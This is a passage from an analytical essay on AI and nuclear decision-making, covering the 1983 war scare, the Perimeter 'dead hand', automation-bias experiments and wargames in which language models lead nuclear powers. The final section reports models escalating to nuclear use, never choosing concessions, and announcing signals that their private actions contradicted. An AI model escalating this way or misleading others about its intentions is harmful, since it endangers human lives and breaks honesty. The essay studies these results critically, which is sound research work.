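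One event could also set off several indicators, so they were not independent. In late October 1983, American bases tightened security after the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, and London and Washington exchanged a surge of coded messages about the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony. Soviet intelligence noticed both changes, which were also consistent with preparations for war.

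The KGB also made it hard to report that nothing was happening. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. Yet the station sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle", because the reports frightened Moscow, which then asked for more.

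These officers had more time than Petrov during the satellite alarm of September 1983, and they had similar doubts. But Petrov told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false, while the London station sent Moscow the evidence it had asked for and left out the doubts. People handled the information at every step, but the result was still misleading. A modern system trained on such reports would learn what headquarters feared as well as what the West was doing.

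By 1984 the KGB had recognized part of the problem, and Shapkin warned the East Germans that a large number of indicators could deceive them. He also pointed out that the West always kept about a third of its nuclear forces at high readiness, so a real attack might produce few of the expected signs. He wanted a shorter list of only the steps an attacker could not avoid. Officers abroad would receive tasks drawn from the list but not the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to discourage boilerplate answers.

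### Able Archer 83

Each year NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise, which ran from 7 to 11 November, introduced new message formats and simulated alerts that took NATO forces from normal readiness to general alert. The Board heard that some American crews taxied aircraft out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Andropov, who by then led the Soviet Union, was seriously ill.

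The Soviet armed forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, and some forces went on 30-minute readiness. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow sent KGB stations in Western Europe a telegram asking about an alert at American bases. According to Gordievsky, the telegram implied that the alert might be the countdown to a first strike, but there was no such alert.

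Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw some of this activity. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) recounts that he decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces in response. Brookings credits him with realising what was happening, but the Board's less flattering account is more convincing. The Board found that the officers in charge had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what a change in Soviet behaviour might mean, and that Washington did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise.

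Perroots still deserves credit for not matching the Soviet alert, although doing so would have been easy to defend. He also kept asking about the episode after most officials had lost interest. In a memo he circulated in January 1989, shortly before he retired, he reported that the alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army had included preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". He asked what might have happened if American forces had begun to prepare too. The memo led to the Board's review.

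Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert. That depends on its data. The American warning system raised no alarm during the exercise, partly because analysts assumed that Soviet units they knew nothing about had not increased their readiness. Software using the same unfounded assumption might also have raised no alarm. A faster system could have shown Perroots the Soviet preparations as they happened, which would have made restraint harder. Two senior CIA officials concluded in 1989 that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences", according to records published by the National Security Archive.

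Perroots needed an explanation of the Soviet alert as much as he needed earlier news of it. Western double agents had found some of the evidence for one when they learned that Warsaw Pact services were searching urgently for signs of an attack, but American officials had not connected this to the main list of indicators in their own warning system.

### Did Moscow come close to acting?

The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some of their forces had prepared to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack. It admitted that it was hard to tell how worried they were. American intelligence had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of war was mainly propaganda.

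Several historians think the Board overstated its case. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that evidence of what the Warsaw Pact believed must come from its own archives, not from American intelligence. The Politburo records that historians have seen do not mention Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later chief of the General Staff, did not remember the exercise by name, but he recalled the larger manoeuvres around it. The strategist Andrian Danilevich remembered frightening moments in 1983 but no sense in the General Staff of an immediate threat.

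This is a serious objection, since the Board wrote before those archives opened and had to infer fear largely from the movements of forces. But some Politburo files are still closed, and Andropov may have held important conversations in hospital. A confidential Soviet analysis from February 1984 said that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell apart from real preparations for an attack. This is better evidence of worry than a public speech, but it does not show that anyone thought an attack had begun. The American record has also become harder to consult, because in 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on the episode, including Perroots's memo, from its published history.

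Some Soviet air units probably prepared for nuclear war, but there is no good evidence that the Kremlin was about to order an attack, and no one has shown that the RYAN model played a part in the alert. An American counter-alert would have been the most dangerous step, because Soviet officers would then have had real American preparations to report.

The Board mainly criticized American analysts who had offered a single confident answer. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was and how much harm would result if the government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought Soviet fear unlikely and still advised caution, because ignoring real fear could lead to war. Schelling's rule for doubtful alarms weighs the same two factors. An AI system that reports only the most probable explanation would leave out the harm of wrongly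 rejecting a less likely one.

### Perimeter, step by step

An attacker could exploit the Soviet command system's dependence on a few leaders. Probably no more than three politicians could authorize a nuclear launch, and missile crews needed unlocking codes that only the top leadership could release. In a surprise attack, the leaders might have ten minutes at most to respond. Soviet planners feared that the American Pershing II missiles arriving in West Germany in late 1983 could hit Moscow in about eight minutes. They believed the missiles had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. Three Soviet leaders also died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. The Board wrote that if the leadership failed to authorize a response, the arsenal would "probably sit by, helpless".

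Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to solve this problem. The first four steps in the table follow the outline in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). The last two follow David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the late Cold War arms race.

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The high command switches the system on, normally only in a crisis | People |
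| Detection | Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory | Machine |
| Link test | The system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership; if it can, authority stays there | Machine |
| Transfer | If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too and gives launch authority to officers in a protected bunker | Machine |
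| Decision | The officers launch command rockets | People |
| Broadcast | The rockets fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles | Machine |

The command rockets can transmit launch orders when cables and radio stations have been lost. The United States had its own command rockets until 1991, but people would have decided when to use them. Perimeter was unusual because the machine determined when the bunker crew had the authority to launch. It still kept a human in the loop, since nothing would launch until the crew acted.

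Former Soviet officials disagreed about how automatic Perimeter was. In interviews in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, described a system that could launch everything without a human decision. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said that designers had proposed a fully automatic version and the General Staff had rejected it. Hoffman also concludes that the Soviet Union considered full automation but decided against it. This account is more likely, but it rests mainly on recollections, and no outsider has examined the system.

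According to Hoffman, Perimeter had a full test in November 1984 and began regular duty in early 1985, so it was probably not in service during Able Archer. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it still existed and was on duty. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it "may still be active in some form". The public does not know what sensors it now uses or whether Russia has automated more of it.

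### Does a dead hand make waiting safer?

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, later defended it as a protection against haste. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, and the country could still retaliate if it was real, even if he had been killed. The satellite alarm of September 1983 shows the advantage, because sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared sensor but cannot produce the ground shocks or radiation that Perimeter was designed to detect.

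This is a good argument, but Perimeter protected the launch order, not the missiles. A leader who feared losing his silos would still have had a reason to fire before the warheads landed, though less of one if he was content with the smaller force that would survive. There is no clear sign that Soviet commanders became more patient after 1985. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive described a strong Soviet bias towards a massive first strike if NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons.

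Perimeter's secrecy also limited its value. The system could not deter American leaders because they did not know about it, though it might have calmed a Soviet leader.

It also added a new way to fail, because a single event could satisfy both tests, even though they look independent. If an accident or terrorists set off one nuclear weapon in Moscow, the sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion, and the same blast could cut the link to the leadership. Both tests would then point to an American attack that had not happened.

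The bunker crew would be the last safeguard, and it would have very little information. In June 1980, American officers could at least telephone NORAD, whereas Perimeter's crew would receive authority to fire because nobody was answering. The crew might have other sources of information or refuse to fire, but a designer could not count on either.

A system that waits for explosions is probably safer for a country that would otherwise launch on warning, provided that its leaders actually wait. It has less benefit for a country that already plans to absorb an attack, and it adds a risk of accidental war.

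### An American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a dead hand for the United States. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and an enemy might hope to destroy the government before it could give an order. They suggested an AI system that could detect an attack, decide how to respond based on choices made in advance, and direct American forces.

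Despite the name, this system would act earlier than Perimeter, which waits for a nuclear explosion and then gives the decision to people. To beat a short flight time, it would have to act on sensor reports before anything had exploded. In November 1979, it would have had to detect that the mass attack on NORAD's screens contradicted the direct feeds, with no officer to stop it if it failed. It would be closer to automatic launch on warning, without the patience that Yarynich saw as Perimeter's main benefit.

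*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) rejects the proposal because software can malfunction, hackers can attack it, and people may trust it too much. It cites the automated flight-control system that contributed to the fatal crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. It recommends strengthening the forces that can survive an attack instead. This is the better answer for the United States, because its submarines can retaliate later and its airborne command posts can send the order. If those posts or their communications are vulnerable, the government can add more without giving a computer the decision.

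The hardest case for this reply is a sudden attack that kills the president and the successors before anyone can take over. More submarines would not help if nobody with authority could give them an order. But a president could delegate authority in advance to a commander in a protected place. The commander might misuse that authority, but can at least ask who attacked and whether the report makes sense.

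Schwartz and Horowitz also worry about states that want such a system for blackmail. A government that has given up control over the launch decision could threaten to use nuclear weapons in a dispute where nobody would otherwise believe it, and their surveys suggest that automation can make such threats somewhat more effective. The government would have trouble proving that the system was real, because an enemy who saw the code might find a way to defeat it. A state could also falsely claim to have a system. Outsiders would find it just as hard to verify that a state did not have one, which is the main weakness of the treaty against automated launch that Schwartz and Horowitz propose.

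States that fear an attack on their leaders, as the Soviet Union did, are the most tempted to build a dead hand. Better submarines or mobile missiles might make them less afraid, but their rivals would hardly welcome those improvements. Some of the weapons the United States develops to threaten enemy command posts give these states more reason to automate retaliation.

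## Experiments on how people use machine advice and respond to machine threats

Researchers can put volunteers in a position similar to Stanislav Petrov's and change one thing at a time. They cannot do this with the real event, for example by repeating his shift with a different officer or with a warning system that had never made a mistake. They have used such experiments to study how readily people follow a machine that is wrong, and whether people give in to a threat that a machine would carry out.

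### A false warning from a reliable program

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes the experiment closest to Petrov's situation, which was done for an undergraduate thesis with 113 people. Each participant had one minute and 45 seconds to respond to each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In that time they read 25 early-warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to launch a nuclear strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

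One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had manipulated its answers. The program was reliable in all four practice crises for one of these two groups, but for the other it failed once, reporting a very high risk when the indicators looked calm.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the program put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Of the people whose program had never failed, 31.4% launched, compared with 9.1% of those who had seen the program fail and 8.8% of those without a program.

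These percentages are consistent with groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the main result rests on 11 launches in one group and three in another. The effect is probably real, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

People generally launched once their own estimate of the danger passed about 61%. That is between the thresholds for vulnerable forces (one third) and survivable forces (eight ninths) in the illustrative game. The program's estimate of 67% was just above 61%, so anyone who accepted that estimate would probably have launched even without the program's recommendation. An early-warning system that reports only a probability could therefore have much the same effect as one that also gives advice.

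Participants had some reason to trust the program. They had about four seconds to read each indicator, and the program had been right all four times. But four successes are weak evidence, because a program that is right only 80% of the time would get four in a row right about 41% of the time.

Tao acknowledges that the experiment had no group with a human adviser. People might have followed a confident intelligence officer just as readily, in which case the problem would be deference to any trusted adviser. Most participants (68%) also said they had no significant relevant expertise.

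According to Tao, the effect could be smaller in a real crisis because officials might check more carefully when millions of lives were at stake, and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because officials would be under far more stress, the software might combine thousands of indicators that no one could read, and they might have seen it work well for years. Research in other fields supports the last concern. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people make significantly more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A very accurate warning system could therefore leave its crew badly prepared for its first serious mistake.

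Seeing the program fail once during practice almost eliminated the effect. Petrov had likewise learned the faults of the Soviet satellite system on the job. This training method is promising but incomplete. The final crisis contained only a false warning, so anyone who ignored the program made the right choice. Training that taught crews to dismiss true warnings as well would replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. A better test would mix true and false warnings and come months after the training instead of minutes.

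### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simpler task to a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

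People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are wary, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. The lower rate among those with the most background is the least certain result, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since about half the advice was right.

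In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of these trials and civilians in 45.1%.

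All four figures are percentages of all easy trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill.

The high figures for rejected advice are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever the AI was right and the person did not change their answer. Each cadet had five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so about 524 trials across all cadets should have included advice. The reported total of 516 seems to cover nearly all of them. If so, many "rejections" must have come from people who had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

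A similar correction makes the cadets look better. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time but the civilians only 52%, hardly better than guessing. If their first answers in the easy rounds were about as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer on the AI's advice about 11% of the time and civilians about 35%. This rough estimate puts the civilians close to the 31.4% in Tao's experiment.

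It is less clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets had also passed a selective admissions process, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when the public had much more experience with chatbots. Among all participants, those who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against knowledge of AI as the main explanation.

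This experiment did include human advisers, and neither the cadets nor the matched civilians changed their answers significantly more often on an AI's advice than on a human analyst's. Some of the deference in Tao's experiment may therefore have been ordinary trust in an adviser.

The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's reputation. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. In the experiment, a "tested" adviser was no more accurate than an untested one, so the cadets' extra trust was not well calibrated, although Kahn and colleagues see it that way. If officers base their trust on a system's official test record, how well calibrated that trust is will depend on how well the tests measure the system's accuracy.

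### When a group consults the machine

Tao's participants and the cadets decided alone, but nuclear warnings normally go to several people who confer. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop that the European Leadership Network held to study how groups make decisions. The workshop's participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers.

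Each group played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round the players had only intelligence updates, diplomacy and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added software that warned players, before they discussed a choice, where bias might affect it.

The groups treated the AI's output as confirmation when it agreed with their view and tended to set it aside when it didn't. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. AI used this way corrects few mistakes and makes people surer of them. Participants also worried that leaders might take bigger risks if the estimated probability of war was low. Such false reassurance gets less attention than false alarms but could be just as dangerous in a crisis.

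In June 1980, officers at several posts compared what they saw and found the error. The workshop gives some reason to doubt that a group will always do this. Participants noticed that people who spoke confidently gained authority, and that once a group had tentatively agreed, reopening the question seemed socially difficult. If the most confident person has relied on the software, the others may add little as a check on it.

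This is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. Pogrebna and Paul report impressions from discussion and no measured effects. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from the bias warnings or from practice.

### How good is human judgement without a machine?

In Tao's experiment, people without a program did much better than people who trusted one, but this doesn't show that unaided judgement about nuclear weapons is sound. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) studied judgement without AI by surveying 2,957 American adults about a fictional war that began when Iran attacked the United States. Respondents could continue a ground war that the United States would probably win, or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city.

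When the scenario did not mention American deaths, 13.8% of participants preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50% when it projected 40,000 American deaths. This rise may not be a bias, since saving more lives is a stronger reason to end a war. The number of Iranian deaths often made little difference, which is more troubling. When fewer than 8,000 American lives were at risk, a strike that would kill two million civilians had about as much support as one that would kill 100,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

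Support for a nuclear strike also depended on which options respondents were given. Half of the respondents first chose between the ground war and the two-million-death strike, and 27.6% chose the strike. When the 100,000-death strike was added, support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40.0%. Slovic and colleagues argue that the smaller strike seemed like a lesser evil compared with the larger one.

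Part of this rise has a simpler explanation, because someone can consistently think that two million deaths are too many and 100,000 are acceptable. The other half of the sample, who considered the 100,000-death strike first and then saw the same three options, provides a cleaner test. In that half, 32.2% chose a nuclear strike. The two halves differed by about eight points on the same final question, apparently because of what they had seen earlier. Seeing both strikes side by side also moved 59 people the other way, from choosing a strike to choosing the ground war.

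The participants were ordinary Americans answering an online survey, and a president with expert advisers might choose differently. But presidents also receive lists of options. On 16 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers spent much of their time discussing air strikes of different sizes, which may have made the smallest strike look moderate.

People who design software that drafts military options will therefore influence which option is chosen, perhaps unintentionally. A program could place a limited nuclear strike next to an enormous one because both are in the war plan. It could also include a serious non-nuclear option in every list, as Slovic and colleagues recommend. They also want mandatory time for deliberation and formal opportunities to dissent, and they don't think one person should have sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Their results are a good reason not to treat human control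 as a sufficient safeguard, but they don't show that a machine would choose better.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

The idea that automation could make nuclear blackmail more believable comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

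Carrying out a nuclear threat could be suicidal, so as long as a leader keeps the final decision, the opponent can hope the leader will back down. Strategists call giving up the freedom to back down "tying one's hands". A computer can tie a leader's hands very tightly because it will fire when its conditions are met, whatever the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to consider them. Perimeter tied them less tightly because a bunker crew still had to act.

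Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on two samples of the British public and one sample of members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect the NATO attack.

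| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person read | One version | One version | Both versions, in random order |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
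| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | About 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the 2023 version, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed this sentence in 2024 because a real system might include an override. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the evidence that it made them back down was no longer statistically significant.

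The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more cautious without making them think nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, or that they thought backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the nine-point difference represents only about ten MPs, and each MP read both versions, so they could see what the researchers were comparing. An automated threat may give a government some extra leverage, but the evidence isn't consistent enough to say how much. Even in the 2023 sample, support for attacking was between 42% and 47% in the two versions.

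The scenario also makes automation look more useful than it might be in practice. In it, British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is on, whereas a real government would probably have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz asked respondents only whether Britain should join the NATO attack, but a government that feared an accidental launch might also consider raising its own nuclear alert or trying to destroy the system first. By Schelling's reasoning, an automated threat could therefore win a concession and still make the crisis less stable.

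An earlier wargame suggests that commanders might make similar threats with conventional weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This combination is worrying because a commander who wants to look determined may hand over control when a mistake would do the most harm.

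Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. They also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The study was exploratory and predates today's language models. It shows how this kind of escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

### What the results can say about a real crisis

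Tao, and Schwartz and Horowitz, randomly assigned people to different versions of a crisis, so when the groups behaved differently, the change in the scenario was probably the cause. Most wargames don't allow this conclusion. According to one essay in War on the Rocks, most games presented as analytic lack enough control games or adequate measures of statistical significance. But another War on the Rocks contributor did better by running nearly identical games in which some players learned that an enemy had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft.

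An advantage of wargames is that players can do things the designers did not expect and explain why. A survey about autonomous weapons would probably not have included a question about changing the weapons' settings to send a message. Experts are also willing to play. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

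None of these methods can give the probability that a real officer would act on a false alarm, so Tao's 31.4% is not an estimate for a warning crew. The participants knew that nobody would die, and hardly any had worked with the kind of system they were judging. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold for real crews. People trusted a program more after it had done well and less after they had seen it fail, which agrees with research on automation in other fields.

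Much of the apparent difference in risk between Tao's 31.4% and the cadets' 3.9% comes from how the researchers set up the experiments and counted the results.

| | Tao | Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew about the AI's accuracy | They had seen it do well in four crises | A sentence about how much testing it had undergone |
| When they saw its advice | Together with the evidence | After giving an answer of their own |
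| How they could check it | By weighing 25 indicators | By comparing a picture with a guide |
| What the percentage counts | Everyone who received the false warning | All easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Who took part | Mostly people without relevant expertise | Cadets with military training and some education in AI |

The rough correction for how the results were counted raises the cadets' figure from 3.9% to about 11%. The remaining gap probably has several causes. The cadets had not seen the AI succeed, so they had less reason to trust it. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the workshop groups were similarly reluctant to accept output that contradicted their views. Finally, the cadets could do the task, while the civilians, who had also answered first, could barely tell the aircraft apart and gave up right answers about three times as often.

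A commander could copy part of this procedure by having warning officers record their own assessment before they see the software's. This would use some of the few minutes available and could make officers too stubborn when the software was right. An experiment with serving officers could measure both effects if it included true and false warnings and a human adviser for comparison. If the effect were as large as Tao's, about 45 officers in each group would probably be enough to detect it.

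If being able to check a machine's advice protects people, the risk differs along the chain of command. A warning officer with a direct radar feed is more like the cadets. A president who hears a single probability in a short briefing is closer to Tao's participants, and has no raw data to compare it with.

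## Simulated crises in which language models decide

In the experiments on trust, researchers controlled what the machine advised. Other studies test what language models recommend on their own, usually by having a model lead an invented country through a crisis. The models often choose nuclear threats and sometimes nuclear strikes, but how often depends heavily on the test's setup.

In an influential early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). The study covered five models. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none had de-escalated by the end. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one without further training on human ratings of its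 answers. Even so, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that this game had no nuclear options.

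### How Payne's nuclear game works

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the other two six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

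The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, while State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Alpha's president, like Kennedy, is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak after early setbacks. Beta's premier, like Khrushchev, is shrewd, unpredictable and from a humble background.

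On each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and a private action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move at the same time. The models choose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They see only descriptions of the actions, and the program uses the numbers in the table to work out the result.

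| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, forward deployment, a test explosion, a threat against the enemy's forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, mostly on military targets in the disputed area |
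| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities, then a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher number gains territory, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Threats to destroy cities earn little until one side has used a nuclear weapon. Payne also added accidents. When a model chooses an action numbered 125 or higher, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of moving it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident is told that it was an accident.

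### Frequent nuclear use, no concessions

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450) or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat to destroy cities (850) or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model has 14 results because a game that a model plays against itself counts twice. The bottom row therefore represents one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides had been told to expect a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only through accidents.

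The models' public signals poorly predicted their actions at the most dangerous moments. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than it had announced 70% of the time in the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear weapons come in. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make models unable to concede, or that they may predict that any concession would ruin their reputation.

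The rules offer a simpler explanation. A concession usually hands territory to the opponent, and the score gives no credit for avoiding a war. The scenarios also warn leaders that backing down will cost them allies or invite new challenges. A model could de-escalate by returning to the starting line and lose less than by conceding. Kennedy and Khrushchev made concessions in 1962 to keep their countries from being destroyed, a goal this game doesn't reward.

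### What the "95%" counts

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London quoted Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. His paper gives 95% both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side reached tactical nuclear use or higher.

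Both figures are correct, since each comes to 20 of the 21 games. The one game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself. It lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

The 95% figure does not mean that models chose nuclear strikes in 95% of their decisions. Payne counts 28 decisions at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11% of all decisions. The count of "use" may also be slightly too high, because it includes every action from 450 upwards, and those at 850 and 950 are threats. A side that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would be counted as using nuclear weapons without having fired one.

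### Did deadlines make GPT-5.2 more aggressive?

Nine of the games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (halfway between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). It reached tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline.

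The other two models hardly changed. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, and Gemini's average action stayed at about 180. GPT-5.2 was unusually restrained without a deadline but behaved much like its rivals with one, when its average action rose from 78 to 200, almost the same as Claude's 198.

A gap between one in six and eight in eight is unlikely to be due to chance, but the deadline may not have caused it. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the leader was told that their government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

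GPT-5.2 seems to have played a scenario about mineral deposits twice, once in an open-ended game and once in a game that ended on turn 15, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In the open-ended game, which reached turn 40, its stated aim was to recover territory while "avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". On the last turn of the 15-turn game, its stated reasoning was that there was "no future turn to recover", and it ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. This supports Payne's interpretation, but it is only one game of each kind, against different opponents.

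These deadlines also provide little evidence about the effects of decision time, because GPT-5.2 could reason as long on the last turn as on the first. They instead made waiting more dangerous. In Schelling's terms, a leader who expects certain defeat tomorrow needs less reason to strike today. The game exaggerates this effect because nobody can retaliate after the final turn, whereas a real government that fires a nuclear weapon at a deadline could still face retaliation afterward. To test the effects of decision time, researchers would have to vary how much reasoning or checking a model may do before each move while keeping the scenario the same.

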